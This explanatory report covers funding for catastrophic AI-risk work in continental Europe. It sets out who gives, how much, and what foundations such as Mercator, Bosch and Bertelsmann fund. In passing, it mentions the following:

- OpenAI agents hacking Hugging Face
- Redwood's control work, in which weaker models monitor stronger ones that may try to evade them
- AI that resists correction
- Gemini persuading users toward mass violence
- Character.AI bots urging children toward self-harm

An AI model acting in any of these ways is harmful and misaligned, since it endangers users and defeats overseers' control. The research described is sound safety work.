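# European private foundations, wealthy donors and the funding of work on catastrophic AI risk

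## What is catastrophic AI risk, and who pays for work to reduce it?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or societal collapse. A terrorist group might use a model to design a pathogen, an accident might spread through systems that people depend on, or an AI system might pursue goals its makers never intended and resist correction. The concern centres on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. No harm on this scale has happened, but there have been smaller incidents. In July 2026, for example, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days.

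Research, testing, policy work or advocacy counts as frontier-risk work if its stated main aim is to reduce catastrophic AI risk. Governments and AI companies pay for part of it. Private donors pay for much of the rest. These donors are few and mostly American, and one grant-maker gives far more than any other. Several large European foundations spend money on AI, but few of their known grants go to frontier-risk work.

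### Frontier-risk work and AI-and-society work

Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory in California, does technical research on AI control, the field's term for procedures that keep a powerful model from doing damage even if it tries to get round them. In one procedure, a weaker model that the researchers trust reads what the stronger one writes and passes suspicious cases to a person. A Stanford team under Percy Liang built Cybench, a set of hacking exercises that tests how dangerous a model would be in an attacker's hands. Developers and government institutes run it before a model's release. The American grant-maker Coefficient Giving supported both projects, and its essay *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) presents them as examples of what philanthropy can achieve.

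Policy work looks more like ordinary politics. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is building up polling and press work to defend the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Political support for the institute has weakened. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) records a $100,000 grant for the think tank's polling and press work.

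AI-and-society work deals with AI's effects on rights, discrimination, labour, democracy, market power and the environment. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI promised $2m to a research network on how AI affects children and how to protect them. The research teams keep control of their conclusions and will publish negative findings too, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). Another example is a three-year study of cash payments to 3,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois, for which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, helped to raise $60m. He wanted to know what happens to ordinary people if AI transforms the economy. About a third of the participants received $1,000 a month and the others $50, according to Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026). The recipients spent much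 of the money on essentials and felt freer in their choices about work and housing, but it did not cure chronic illness or make housing affordable.

Researchers on projects like these can measure effects that people already experience. Frontier-risk researchers mostly can't, because the harm they fear has not occurred at full scale, so they rely on laboratory tests, small incidents and forecasts. This difference in evidence matters a good deal to foundation boards.

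The clearest example of overlap between the two fields is European. The EU AI Act places duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and the EU AI Office, which was due to gain its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, has to check that companies meet them. Founders Pledge gave $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research, two non-profits, to develop tests of AI manipulation for the Office. An earlier FAR.AI test had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused when asked for the same thing directly. Founders Pledge reports that after FAR.AI disclosed this, Google cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. A donor who cares about democracy could reasonably fund such tests without having an opinion on human extinction.

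### Who gives, and who decides

A grant-making foundation, such as Stiftung Mercator in Germany, mainly pays other organisations to do the work. Its money usually comes from a founder's gift or bequest, and its trustees approve the larger grants, which staff propose. A new subject therefore tends to need a trustee or staff member who pushes the foundation to take it up. A grant may pay for one project or for general running costs (core funding). An operating foundation, such as Bertelsmann Stiftung, can be funded in the same way but spends its money mainly on projects run by its own staff, so much less of it is available to outside groups.

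Company-linked foundations get their money from shares in a business or gifts from it. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, has an "AI resilience" programme, run by an OpenAI co-founder, that seeks practical technical ways to raise AI's benefits and lower its risks. Only part of the foundation's giving concerns catastrophe. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50m for 163 American non-profits, including arts groups and local newsrooms, to explore how AI might help their work. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, plans a fund with 5% of its shares, subject to its stockholders' approval. The company will own the fund outright, and its board will decide whether to add more shares as the company's value grows. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) rules out using those shares for lobbying or political giving, which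 would leave some policy work to other donors.

A pooled fund combines money from several donors, and one team picks the grants. The Astralis Foundation, a British non-profit with a Swedish sister foundation, pools money from more than a dozen donors in several countries and refuses donations from the major AI companies and their employees.

Living donors give from their own fortunes and make the final decisions, though they may rely heavily on others for advice. Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had given away more than $4bn by late 2025 and still had around $21bn, nearly half of it already in their foundation, Good Ventures, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. Coefficient Giving finds and investigates most of their grants. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where a panel of part-time evaluators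 recommends recipients and amounts.

Donation advisers such as Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge evaluate charities and advise donors on which to support. Donors can refuse the advice, but busy ones often follow it, so an adviser with a small staff can steer very large sums. The categories overlap, since Longview and Founders Pledge also run their own funds, and Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 individual donors besides its main one.

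### How much money there is, and whose

The best public overview of this funding is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, an American grant platform and one of the smaller funders. Many of its figures are informed guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grant-maker, mainly with Tuna and Moskovitz's money | $409m | $1bn |
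| OpenAI Foundation | Company-linked foundation | none | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donation adviser with its own funds | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund, UK and Sweden | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds for Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | Shared grant rounds, launched in July 2026 | none | $45m |
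| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Pooled fund for urgent gaps | about $15m | $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | $20m |

Four smaller funders bring the expected total for 2026 to about $1.85bn, up from about $566m in 2025, and Coefficient Giving's share would fall from 72% to 54%. The 2026 figures may overstate how much the funding base is broadening. The OpenAI Foundation had published no list of its AI resilience grants by 1 November 2026, and without its $250m Coefficient Giving's share would be 62%. Longview's $200m comes from a recruitment page that it has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100m is an upper limit that also covers animal welfare. Moskovitz supplies $29m of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and part of the money at Lightcone Commons, so counting organisations overstates how varied the sources are.

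Coefficient Giving, the leading funder, has rapidly increased its commitments. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people at $168m in 2024 and $351m in 2025, with more than $1bn likely in 2026. It committed $352m in August 2026 alone. These figures are for money promised, sometimes over several years, such as $68m over three years for the research group Epoch AI and more than $70m over two years for Redwood. The largest commitment, $160m, went to Resolution, a new organisation, for research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

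Philanthropy pays for only part of this work. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates that government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. That is one person's count, but the direction is plausible. Britain's AI Security Institute runs a fund for alignment research that had reached £27m by February 2026, including £5.6m from OpenAI. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, lists 60 projects in eight countries among the fund's first grants.

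Far larger sums may follow from the AI companies' success. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40bn a year to American giving for all causes. Stan (2026) notes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this is a projection that depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Anthropic has now done so, at a value of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112bn at the listing price, but many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall that has nonprofits preparing to scale*. Nobody knows how much will go to frontier-risk work. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* expects a strong influence from effective altruism,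 a movement that urges people to give where the evidence suggests a donation does most good. Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving, so the concentration of funding extends to the press that covers the field.

This ties the money for checking AI companies to those companies' value. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes also depend heavily on AI, but gives no figures. Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. In November 2025 it was worth an estimated $500m, a small part of his and his wife's wealth, although Anthropic's value has risen steeply since then.

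### The largest funder's case for more funders

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has itself argued that the field relies on it too much, partly because it can overlook good opportunities. It admits that it was slow to see how much more valuable progress in AI had made technical safety research, and says it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some. Good Ventures also chooses not to support some good projects, including some conservative policy groups.

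The argument most relevant to Europe comes from Coefficient Giving, which writes that a policy group's funding affects its standing, so an organisation working on European policy benefits from "having identifiably European funders". It offers no data for this, but the reasoning is clear, since a legislator in Brussels can more easily dismiss a group funded by an American technology fortune than one backed by a well-known German or Dutch foundation. Many grantees also want only a minority of their income to come from any single source, so a dollar from a new donor can allow them to accept about a dollar more from Good Ventures.

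Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropy for climate mitigation was $9bn to $15bn in 2023, about 20 times philanthropy for AI safety in 2024. It concluded that it could usually point new donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants.

Coefficient Giving is an interested party because it seeks clients who will give at least $250,000 a year. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that in 2025 its partnerships team grew from two people to ten and the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures, across all causes, more than doubled to over $200m. The two-to-five-times figure is its own estimate, and the essay shows no calculation.

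The argument from volume is also weaker than it was. If Manifund's expected total for 2026 is right and climate giving has not changed, the ratio is now between five and eight. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving said that staff time was the main limit on what it could do. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the launch post of a new funding database, likewise describes a field that is about to receive billions but doesn't have enough people to give the money away well. A European donor with its own staff, its own judgement and a name recognised in Brussels would ease that shortage, while one that only passed money to Coefficient Giving would not. That part of the case looks stronger than it did in 2025.

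### The European puzzle

On present evidence, continental Europe (here the EU, Switzerland and Norway) lacks a domestic funding base for frontier-risk work, meaning enough recurring money from donors in Europe to keep European organisations running without American grants. It would otherwise seem a natural home for such donors, because the EU has a law with binding duties for the makers of frontier models and an office to enforce it, and the region has large foundations with AI programmes and staff who know the subject.

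Three of the 13 funders in Manifund's table have roots in continental Europe: Macroscopic, a Swiss organisation founded in 2019; Astralis, through its Swedish sister organisation; and the Global Technology Risk Foundation, founded in 2023 and based in Berlin. In September 2026 the Berlin foundation's co-founder, the investor Jan Beckers, committed €50m over three to seven years. No long-established European foundation, such as Mercator or Bertelsmann, appears in the table. Manifund may have missed a few grants, because *Trace*, its database of more than 4,900 AI safety grants, relies on AI for most of its subject labels and on guesswork for funders that publish nothing, and a foundation might well file a grant for model testing under digital policy. But a programme of tens of millions of euros a year would be hard to overlook.

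## What do European foundations fund when they fund AI?

The large foundations missing from Manifund's table do spend money on AI. They pay for watchdogs that track how governments and companies use algorithms, for work on disinformation and the market power of technology companies, and for helping schools, clinics and public offices use AI well. Few of the grants they describe depend on a view about how capable AI will become. The amounts are modest compared with both the foundations' own budgets and what American donors give to frontier-risk work.

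### Watchdogs, elections and market power

Stiftung Mercator publishes its grants with recipients, sums and dates, which makes it the easiest of these foundations to examine. The Schmidt family, merchants from Duisburg, set it up in 1996. Its four fields are climate, social participation, Europe's place in the world and digital society. It approved €55m for 79 projects in 2023 and about €61.3m for 80 new projects in 2025, so its giving is fairly steady.

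Most of this money comes from the Schmidt family's wealth. The Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), Mercator's entry in the German parliament's lobby register, shows that Mercator received about €58.6m in gifts in 2025, with about €48.6m from the Cambiata foundation and €10m from the Meridian foundation. The Schmidts established both foundations. Mercator received no public grants above €10,000. A domestic funding base for frontier-risk work would need similarly steady money.

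Stiftung Mercator lists its projects alphabetically by title. The first ten titles for 2024 and the first ten for 2025 include nine that it labels "Digital Society", with grants totalling €4.46m. In 2024 the foundation approved 108 projects worth €58.5m.

| Theme | Recipients | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Core funding for a watchdog | AlgorithmWatch | €1,650,000 |
| Elections and online information | Democracy Reporting International; Institute for Strategic Dialogue | €1,257,000 |
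| Market power of technology companies | Finanzwende Recherche (two grants); Rebalance Now | €603,300 |
| How the state buys technology | A German association of purchasing managers | €598,500 |
| Civil society's part in AI policy | Network of European Foundations | €250,000 |
| Young people's part in digital policy | Gesellschaft für Informatik, a computing society | €100,000 |

These twenty titles come from one part of an alphabetical list of 188, so they can't show what Mercator has never funded. A grant for testing frontier models could appear later in the list. The titles do give a fair idea of what the digital programme tends to fund.

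The largest of the nine grants goes to AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decisions. It runs for four years from July 2026 and pays for the organisation itself, to help it build a structure that can survive shocks. Democracy Reporting International gets €1m over three years to study what circulates online around European elections. The findings are meant to help officials apply the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue received €257,000 to work out, using material from two German votes, how researchers can study the risks that false or misleading videos pose to elections.

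The market-power grants address the concern that a few companies control too much. Finanzwende Recherche, a German non-profit that studies the financial sector, looks at what happens when large technology companies move into finance and how supervisors should respond. Rebalance Now, which campaigns against monopolies, got €100,000 to build its expertise and contacts. The purchasing managers are working on reforms to public IT buying so that the state depends less on its suppliers.

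Only one of the nine projects has AI in its title, a €250,000 scheme that brought European and American civil society experts together on AI regulation, competition and industrial policy. The others mostly treat AI as one part of digital policy, so any total for a foundation's "AI funding" is uncertain. Funding for AlgorithmWatch clearly belongs in the total, the work on public purchasing might, and whether the research on finance does depends on the definition used.

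Four of the five digital grants from 2025 went to organisations or projects that Mercator had funded before. For example, Finanzwende Recherche received €173,300 in 2024 and €330,000 in 2025. This is good practice, since a foundation learns whom it can trust and gives that partner more, but it leaves newcomers to compete for the remaining money. Mercator can make much larger grants when a subject is central to its plans. The largest of the 20 grants, €7m over five years, pays for teaching about China in German schools and for youth exchanges, and is worth more than all nine digital grants combined.

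Stiftung Mercator's digital programme has increased its focus on market power. *Digital Society*, an earlier statement of the foundation's aims, lists adapting society's basic norms to digital change, protecting democracy from the harmful effects of that change and helping more people take part in public debate. The newly revised strategy adds competition policy to curb the power of a few corporations. Mercator also lobbies for such policy, and spent between €190,001 and €200,000 on lobbying across all its fields in 2025. Its lobbying register entry includes a proposal to bring generative AI and cloud computing under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. The entry also includes talks with a member of parliament about a public register of the AI systems that German authorities use.

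Its staff also follow the frontier debate. In June 2026 a group of AI experts published "Europe 2031", a scenario in which Europe could be sidelined economically and geopolitically within a few years unless it adopts the most ambitious policy programme since the war. AIDAQ's *After Europe 2031* (2026), which describes a Berlin workshop on the subject, reports intense debate about the scenario in Europe's capitals. Stiftung Mercator scheduled a public discussion for 24 August between Philip Fox, a co-author of the scenario, and Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Europe. Critics had objected to the scenario's energy use, its weakening of protections for workers and the environment, and its reliance on American technology companies.

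This was an event, with no known grant to the scenario's authors. It addressed how Europe could prosper and keep control of its own affairs, rather than mass death or loss of human control. Still, by inviting Fox, Mercator had already heard the claim that frontier AI may change everything within a few years, so ignorance of the subject probably doesn't explain what it funds.

### AI in schools and clinics

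Robert Bosch Stiftung, which holds to its founder's belief that technical progress must serve people's well-being, made AI and technology its main theme for 2026. It is unclear how much money this involves. In a press release of 25 February, Robert Bosch Stiftung (2026) promised €8m for work on digital technologies such as AI. Its undated overview, *AI in the Service of the Common Good* (2026), gives a figure of €17m for AI projects in the same year.

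The foundation gives the same three examples in both texts and does not explain the difference in either. The larger figure might include money approved later, payments spread over several years or projects at the foundation's own health campus, but these are guesses. €8m is the safer figure. It would be about 4% of the roughly €195m that the foundation spent in 2025, while €17m would be about 9%.

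Two of the three examples involve using digital technology. The Bosch Health Campus in Stuttgart, which includes a hospital and several research institutes, has a showroom where visitors can try digital health products, which is meant to reduce their doubts about them. M.E.T.A., a scheme with Stanford University, trains people who then teach schoolteachers how to use AI in class. The third example, the European AI & Society Fund, is the main pooled fund for AI-and-society work in Europe and supports groups that monitor and criticise AI.

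In 2025, Robert Bosch Stiftung spent about €124m on health, most notably at its campus, and about €71m on everything else, including schools, social cohesion and rebuilding plans for Ukrainian cities. It also runs a good part of its work itself, so less money is available to outside applicants than its total spending suggests.

The foundation also wrote that prominent people in the technology industry had warned of an upheaval in society and working life at unprecedented speed, and that this deserved its "utmost attention". It then turned to human dignity, fair participation, public services and new ways of learning. None of the three examples is a project on whether the most powerful AI systems are safe, although three examples don't account for all of the €8m, let alone the €17m.

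### Algorithms and public AI

Bertelsmann Stiftung has worked on algorithms for longer than most foundations. Reinhard Mohn founded it in 1977. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, it develops and starts all its projects itself.

Bertelsmann Stiftung's first project in the field, "Ethics of Algorithms", began in 2017. The team collected cases in which automated decisions had gone wrong, examined how algorithms could help allocate daycare places, and produced practical tools. These included Algo.Rules, a set of principles for designing algorithmic systems, and a label to describe how well an AI product meets ethical standards. In September 2022 the foundation replaced the project with a larger one, reframe[Tech], because, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *“Ethics of Algorithms” is now “reframe[Tech]”*, society had discussed ethics enough and needed binding ways to put principles into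 practice. The new team campaigned for a German register of public AI systems, the same idea that Mercator took to parliament.

The two foundations may share this idea partly because they have shared staff. According to re:publica's *Carla Hustedt*, her profile at a German digital conference, Hustedt led "Ethics of Algorithms" until 2021 and then moved to Mercator, where she has directed the digital programme since it began that year and has developed and funded more than 30 projects. She thus shaped early work on AI at two of Germany's best-known foundations, and the field is small enough that a few appointments can decide its priorities.

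Bertelsmann revised its plans again in about 2024. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Strategy update from reframe[Tech]* set out four missions for the following eighteen months: public digital infrastructure, AI skills in public offices, workable application of the AI Act in Germany, and new technology for social services. The foundation complained that utopian fantasies and "dystopian horror scenarios" were drawing attention away from measurable harms, such as everyday discrimination, pollution and poor working conditions in the global south.

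The current status of reframe[Tech] is somewhat unclear. The four contacts listed in its strategy update now work on a project described in Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Digitalization and the Common Good*, which covers data, AI, platforms and digital policy. Yet Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Publikationen*, the publication list for reframe[Tech], includes new titles from 2026. The older project has probably become part of the newer one, though the foundation has not clearly announced this.

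Bertelsmann Stiftung spent €76.2m in 2025, according to preliminary figures in its *Review of our work in 2025*. It spent €1.79m of this on Digitalization and the Common Good, down from €1.93m in 2024. That is 2.3% of the total, which is very little for a foundation with such a reputation in digital policy. It was the smallest item among the foundation's programmes and centres, and Education received about five times as much.

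Bertelsmann Stiftung writes about frontier models mainly as a problem of private power. Its paper *Public AI as a Democratic Countermodel to Private Dominance* argues that a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, control the most advanced models along with the computing capacity, training data and cloud services that others need, which lets them decide how the technology develops with little public control.

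The accompanying white paper proposes a remedy that covers each layer of the technology. Governments would pay for computing power and guarantee open projects access to it. They would treat good datasets as public goods, with safeguards against misuse, and support open-source models so that there is always at least one fully open model nearly as capable as the best private ones. A scale from fully private to fully public would help officials judge how far a project serves these ends.

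This proposal could both reduce and increase frontier risk. Outside researchers can inspect an open model much more thoroughly than one behind a company's paywall, and public computing power would let universities run their own safety tests. But anyone who downloads a capable open model can also train away its safeguards, so many frontier-risk researchers would want strong evidence about its dangers before release. Bertelsmann says that AI should be safe for the public, but its three main recommendations are for open models, computing power and skilled people, and don't include a safety test that a model must pass before release.

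Bertelsmann Stiftung comes closest to frontier AI in a 2025 industrial policy brief with the think tank interface. The brief examines whether the EU's planned AI Gigafactories, which are very large computing centres, can achieve their aim of training and running frontier models. The foundation's *Projektnachrichten* also lists a study on why foundation models, the large general models on which other products are built, can pose risks to the common good. Other recent publications propose ways to simplify the AI Act without weakening its protection of fundamental rights. Bertelsmann therefore has staff who understand the companies, the models and the law, so a frontier-risk organisation would not have to explain the basics to them.

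### University research

The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder independent of the carmaker, funded what may be the largest of these programmes. "Artificial Intelligence and the Society of the Future", now complete, was launched in November 2017 to bring social scientists and engineers together. Volkswagen Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence and the Society of the Future* describes two stages of funding. The foundation first awarded 48 planning grants of up to €150,000 each so that researchers could find partners, agree on a topic and learn to understand one another's disciplines. It then awarded 21 full grants of up to €1.5m each for up to four years.

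The Volkswagen Foundation gives no total for what it spent, but the programme would have cost €38.7m if every recipient had received the maximum, so the actual figure is lower. One of the larger awards, about €1.5m, went to four German universities for a study of everyday conversations with intelligent machines. The researchers wanted to know how such conversations change people's beliefs about algorithms, the way they communicate and the relationships they form, according to the foundation's *Five Projects Approved in "Artificial Intelligence" Funding Initiative*. Other projects in the same group drew on law, molecular biology, philosophy and product design.

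This programme began five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its conference on AI and the future of societies took place in October 2022, the month before that release. Its designers could hardly have been expected to centre it on the dangers of today's frontier models. Even so, its study of conversations with machines now looks far-sighted, and it is closely related to the testing for AI manipulation that FAR.AI and Apart Research are doing for the EU AI Office. The programme also shows that a European foundation can make tens of millions of euros available to AI researchers when it decides to.

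Mercator also gave €3.8m to the universities of Bonn and Cambridge in February 2022 for research on ethical AI, according to the University of Bonn's *Stiftung Mercator awards €3.8 Million to the Universities of Bonn and Cambridge* (2022). This is more than twice the AlgorithmWatch grant. The announcement mentions racial bias in healthcare and misinformation that damages trust in democracy as reasons for the research. The project is called "Desirable Digitalisation: Rethinking AI for Just and Sustainable Futures". Markus Gabriel, a philosopher at Bonn, leads it with Stephen Cave of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, according to idw, a German science news service.

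### How the European AI & Society Fund works

Foundations without their own AI team can join the European AI & Society Fund, whose staff assess proposals, choose projects and help recipients work together. The staff also explain AI policy to the donors, many of whom come to the subject through an interest in human rights, democracy or social justice.

The European AI & Society Fund says in *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* that it has worked with 20 funders since 2020 and awarded €13.6m to organisations in 27 countries. It raised €10m from 18 partners in its latest 18 months of fundraising. The total is still small, although it appears to be growing rapidly. Coefficient Giving has promised $160m to Resolution, a single research organisation, which is roughly ten times what the Fund has ever awarded.

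The partners include many of continental Europe's established foundations. The European AI & Society Fund's earlier announcement, *Over €5 million raised to ensure AI benefits everyone*, lists Mercator, Robert Bosch Stiftung, Fondation de France, Italy's Fondazione Compagnia di San Paolo and the Dutch Adessium Foundation among the campaign's donors. Belgium's King Baudouin Foundation, the Oak Foundation in Geneva and Porticus, which a Dutch business family set up, had supported the Fund's other work. Bertelsmann also took part when the Fund was still called the European AI Fund. The announcement gives no individual sums, so it doesn't show whether Fondation de France or Compagnia di San Paolo treats AI as a serious interest or gave a small amount to stay involved.

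The European AI & Society Fund has announced a €1m contribution from the Dutch Postcode Loterij, a lottery that gives to charities, and described some of the work that such money supports. Observatorio TAS defends delivery riders against the algorithms that set their working conditions. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that chatbots from the company Character.AI had pushed children to harm themselves or commit crimes, and tighter restrictions followed. The Character.AI case concerns the behaviour of an AI system itself, which frightens parents and would also interest a frontier-risk researcher.

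The European AI & Society Fund's "Build" grants strengthen organisations over a couple of years, and some recipients can spend the money as they like. Its targeted grants pay for work on a chosen subject, and it plans to cover climate, labour and the social fabric next. Smaller grants let groups respond quickly to political events or work together. The Fund's *Annual report 2025* lists 60 organisations and 14 individual fellows supported that year. More than half of the groups it supported work mainly on social or environmental justice.

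The latest Build round gives the clearest picture of what the money buys. According to the European AI & Society Fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI*, 24 existing grantees made proposals. The Fund renewed 14 of them for two years, with €1.8m between them, and ended its support for the other ten. Thirteen of the renewals are these:

| Organisation | Sum | Main plans |
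|---|---|---|
| ICCL Enforce, Ireland | €200,000 | Enforcing the AI Act; investigating AI in public bodies |
| Algorithm Audit, Netherlands | €179,400 | A way to evaluate government chatbots |
| European Disability Forum | €160,000 | Accessible AI; complaints under the AI Act |
| European Network Against Racism | €160,000 | Racial justice in digital policy |
| Foxglove, UK and elsewhere | €160,000 | Data centres, workers' rights and Big Tech's dominance |
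| CDT Europe | €120,000 | Remedies for people harmed by AI |
| European Digital Rights (EDRi) | €120,000 | AI Act enforcement, surveillance and the environment |
| European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance | €120,000 | Safer online spaces; research on sex workers' use of AI |
| ANEC, a consumer body | €118,800 | Consumers' interests in technical AI standards |
| Homo Digitalis, Greece | €118,500 | A public list of AI used by authorities |
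| The Good Lobby Italy | €111,709 | Italian AI rules; ties between Big Tech and government |
| Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, Germany | €105,000 | Legal action to hold platforms and AI firms to account |
| Civio, Spain | €77,000 | Journalism and court cases on public algorithms |

Each organisation receives an average of about €64,000 a year, enough for perhaps one member of staff. Algorithm Audit said its earlier grant let it hire more full-time people and lead work on a Dutch technical standard. Civio has won a case in Spain's Supreme Court over the transparency of a public algorithm, and now wants to use that ruling's principles against other authorities that cite security or intellectual property to keep their systems secret. These are good results for such small sums, though the account comes from the Fund and its grantees.

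At least eight of the 13 organisations plan work on the AI Act. This is the closest the Fund's grants come to frontier-risk work, because the Act also covers the makers of general-purpose models. But most of the plans concern other parts of the Act, such as surveillance at borders, discrimination in public services and the complaints that ordinary people can bring. Algorithm Audit will test whether a chatbot built on a large language model answers citizens' questions accurately and fairly. The test would not show whether the underlying model can help someone build a weapon.

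A modest extra grant could extend some of this work to the duties of frontier developers. ICCL Enforce already intends to help shape how regulators enforce the Act, and ANEC already sits in the meetings where the Act's technical standards are written. They might refuse, since both have their own priorities and few staff.

*Strategy 2026-2030*, published by the European AI & Society Fund, continues the Fund's present course. The Fund promises to build a stronger community of public interest groups, bring more money to the field and help donors and grantees act together. Throughout, it opposes a small number of technology companies that it says have captured the direction of AI. That criticism could easily extend to companies racing to build systems they may not be able to control, but the Fund emphasises wealth, power, rights and the environment.

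### How much of this money is American

European digital-rights work is also partly funded with American money. The Fund's announcement of its first €5m named 11 donors to the campaign, five of which are American or give away American fortunes: the Ford Foundation, the William & Flora Hewlett Foundation, George Soros's Open Society Foundations, Luminate and AI Collaborative. Luminate and AI Collaborative both belong to the Omidyar Group, the philanthropic network of eBay's founder, so the five donors represent four separate sources of money. The announcement also listed six foundations as earlier supporters, and three of them (MacArthur, Mott and Mozilla) are American, which brings the total to eight of 17.

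The American donors' share of the money is harder to establish. In May 2025 the Ford Foundation approved $450,000 of core support over three years, worth roughly €400,000. The 11 campaign donors had given a little over €5m at that stage, an average of around €460,000 each. If Ford is typical of the American donors, they supplied about two-fifths of the money. A single large donation from either an American or a European donor could make this estimate badly wrong, so it shows only that the American share matters.

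The donors have different reasons for taking part. The Fund says they share a belief that Europe offers the best chance to pass policies that protect people from AI's harms, which makes it an obvious place to give for an American foundation that has little hope of such laws at home. Eli Sugarman of the Hewlett Foundation said taking part had helped it understand global trends and work out where Europe fits into its new AI grants. If its priorities changed, an American foundation with that interest could leave more easily than Mercator or Robert Bosch Stiftung, which are German.

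The Fund's strategy mentions volatility and cutbacks in philanthropy and calls for a wider range of donors, so that losing one does less damage. The Postcode Loterij's €1m helps, because it is European and worth more than twice Ford's contribution. But the Fund dropped ten of 24 grantees while it was celebrating its fundraising. Even the established field has far too little money for all the groups that want it.

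The digital-rights groups already have the identifiably European funders that Coefficient Giving recommends for policy work. AlgorithmWatch, for example, has funding from a foundation in Essen that has supported German schools, climate research and universities for decades.

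## Who pays for frontier-risk organisations in continental Europe?

Few European organisations that work on frontier risk have a backer like AlgorithmWatch's. Ten frontier-risk organisations in Germany, France, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Czechia have at least one publicly named donor. Only one has a known gift from a traditional foundation (a long-established one such as Mercator or Robert Bosch Stiftung), and that gift was at most €20,000. Most of the other money on record comes from two technology fortunes, one American and one Estonian.

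### The KIRA Center and its German donors

The KIRA Center, whose full German name means Centre for AI Risks and Impacts, is a small Berlin think tank that lobbies and explains advanced AI to politicians and the public. While the EU was negotiating the AI Act, KIRA argued that the law should cover general-purpose models and make the companies that build them, not only the businesses that use them, responsible for testing and transparency. It now wants Germany to set up an AI security institute, and it has sent the government a study on how to expand the country's computing power.

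German lobbyists have to name their larger donors, which makes KIRA's finances easier to follow than most. According to its June 2026 entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, which gives amounts in bands, KIRA received between €170,001 and €180,000 in gifts in 2025 and no public grant above €10,000. Roughly two-thirds of the gift money came from Jan Beckers's Global Technology Risk (GTR) Foundation. Reinhard Wiesemann, a private donor, gave between €30,001 and €40,000, and "Mercator Stiftung" between €10,001 and €20,000. The Mercator gift must have been at least €17,000, because KIRA only had to name donors who gave more than a tenth of the total.

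KIRA doesn't say whether this donor was the foundation in Essen or a separate Swiss one with a similar name. The Essen foundation seems more likely, since it works on German digital policy and later invited KIRA's Philip Fox to discuss the "Europe 2031" scenario. Its grant to AlgorithmWatch is more than 80 times as large as this gift, but KIRA can spend the gift on any of its charitable purposes, and small organisations often need unrestricted money most.

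KIRA's previous entry in the Bundestag's register shows between €140,001 and €150,000 in gifts for 2024. Wiesemann was the largest donor, followed by another individual, Joel Richard, and then the GTR Foundation. In 2025 the GTR Foundation gave about three times as much as in 2024, Wiesemann gave less and Richard was no longer among the named donors. KIRA grew but came to depend on the GTR Foundation for most of its gifts. Its named donors included no American grant-maker in either year, whereas at least five of the other nine organisations have received American money.

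These sums are far smaller than what KIRA wants the state to spend. *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* (Fox and Leicht, 2025) proposed an institute that would spot AI trends early, advise the government on national security and research the threats that AI makes possible. It would be a state-owned company rather than an ordinary public authority, so that it could offer competitive pay to leading experts. As a benchmark, the paper cited British plans to spend about €60m a year, more than 300 times what KIRA received in gifts in 2025. Even a small chance of success could therefore make a gift to such a group worthwhile. However, Germany had no such institute when the paper was written, and KIRA was still asking for one in June 2026.

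### Ten organisations and the donors on record

The best evidence for the other nine organisations comes from the donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes the grants it recommends to Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, lists its own grants. Open Philanthropy, which later became Coefficient Giving, announced one grant each in *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance General Support* and *Talos Network General Support*.

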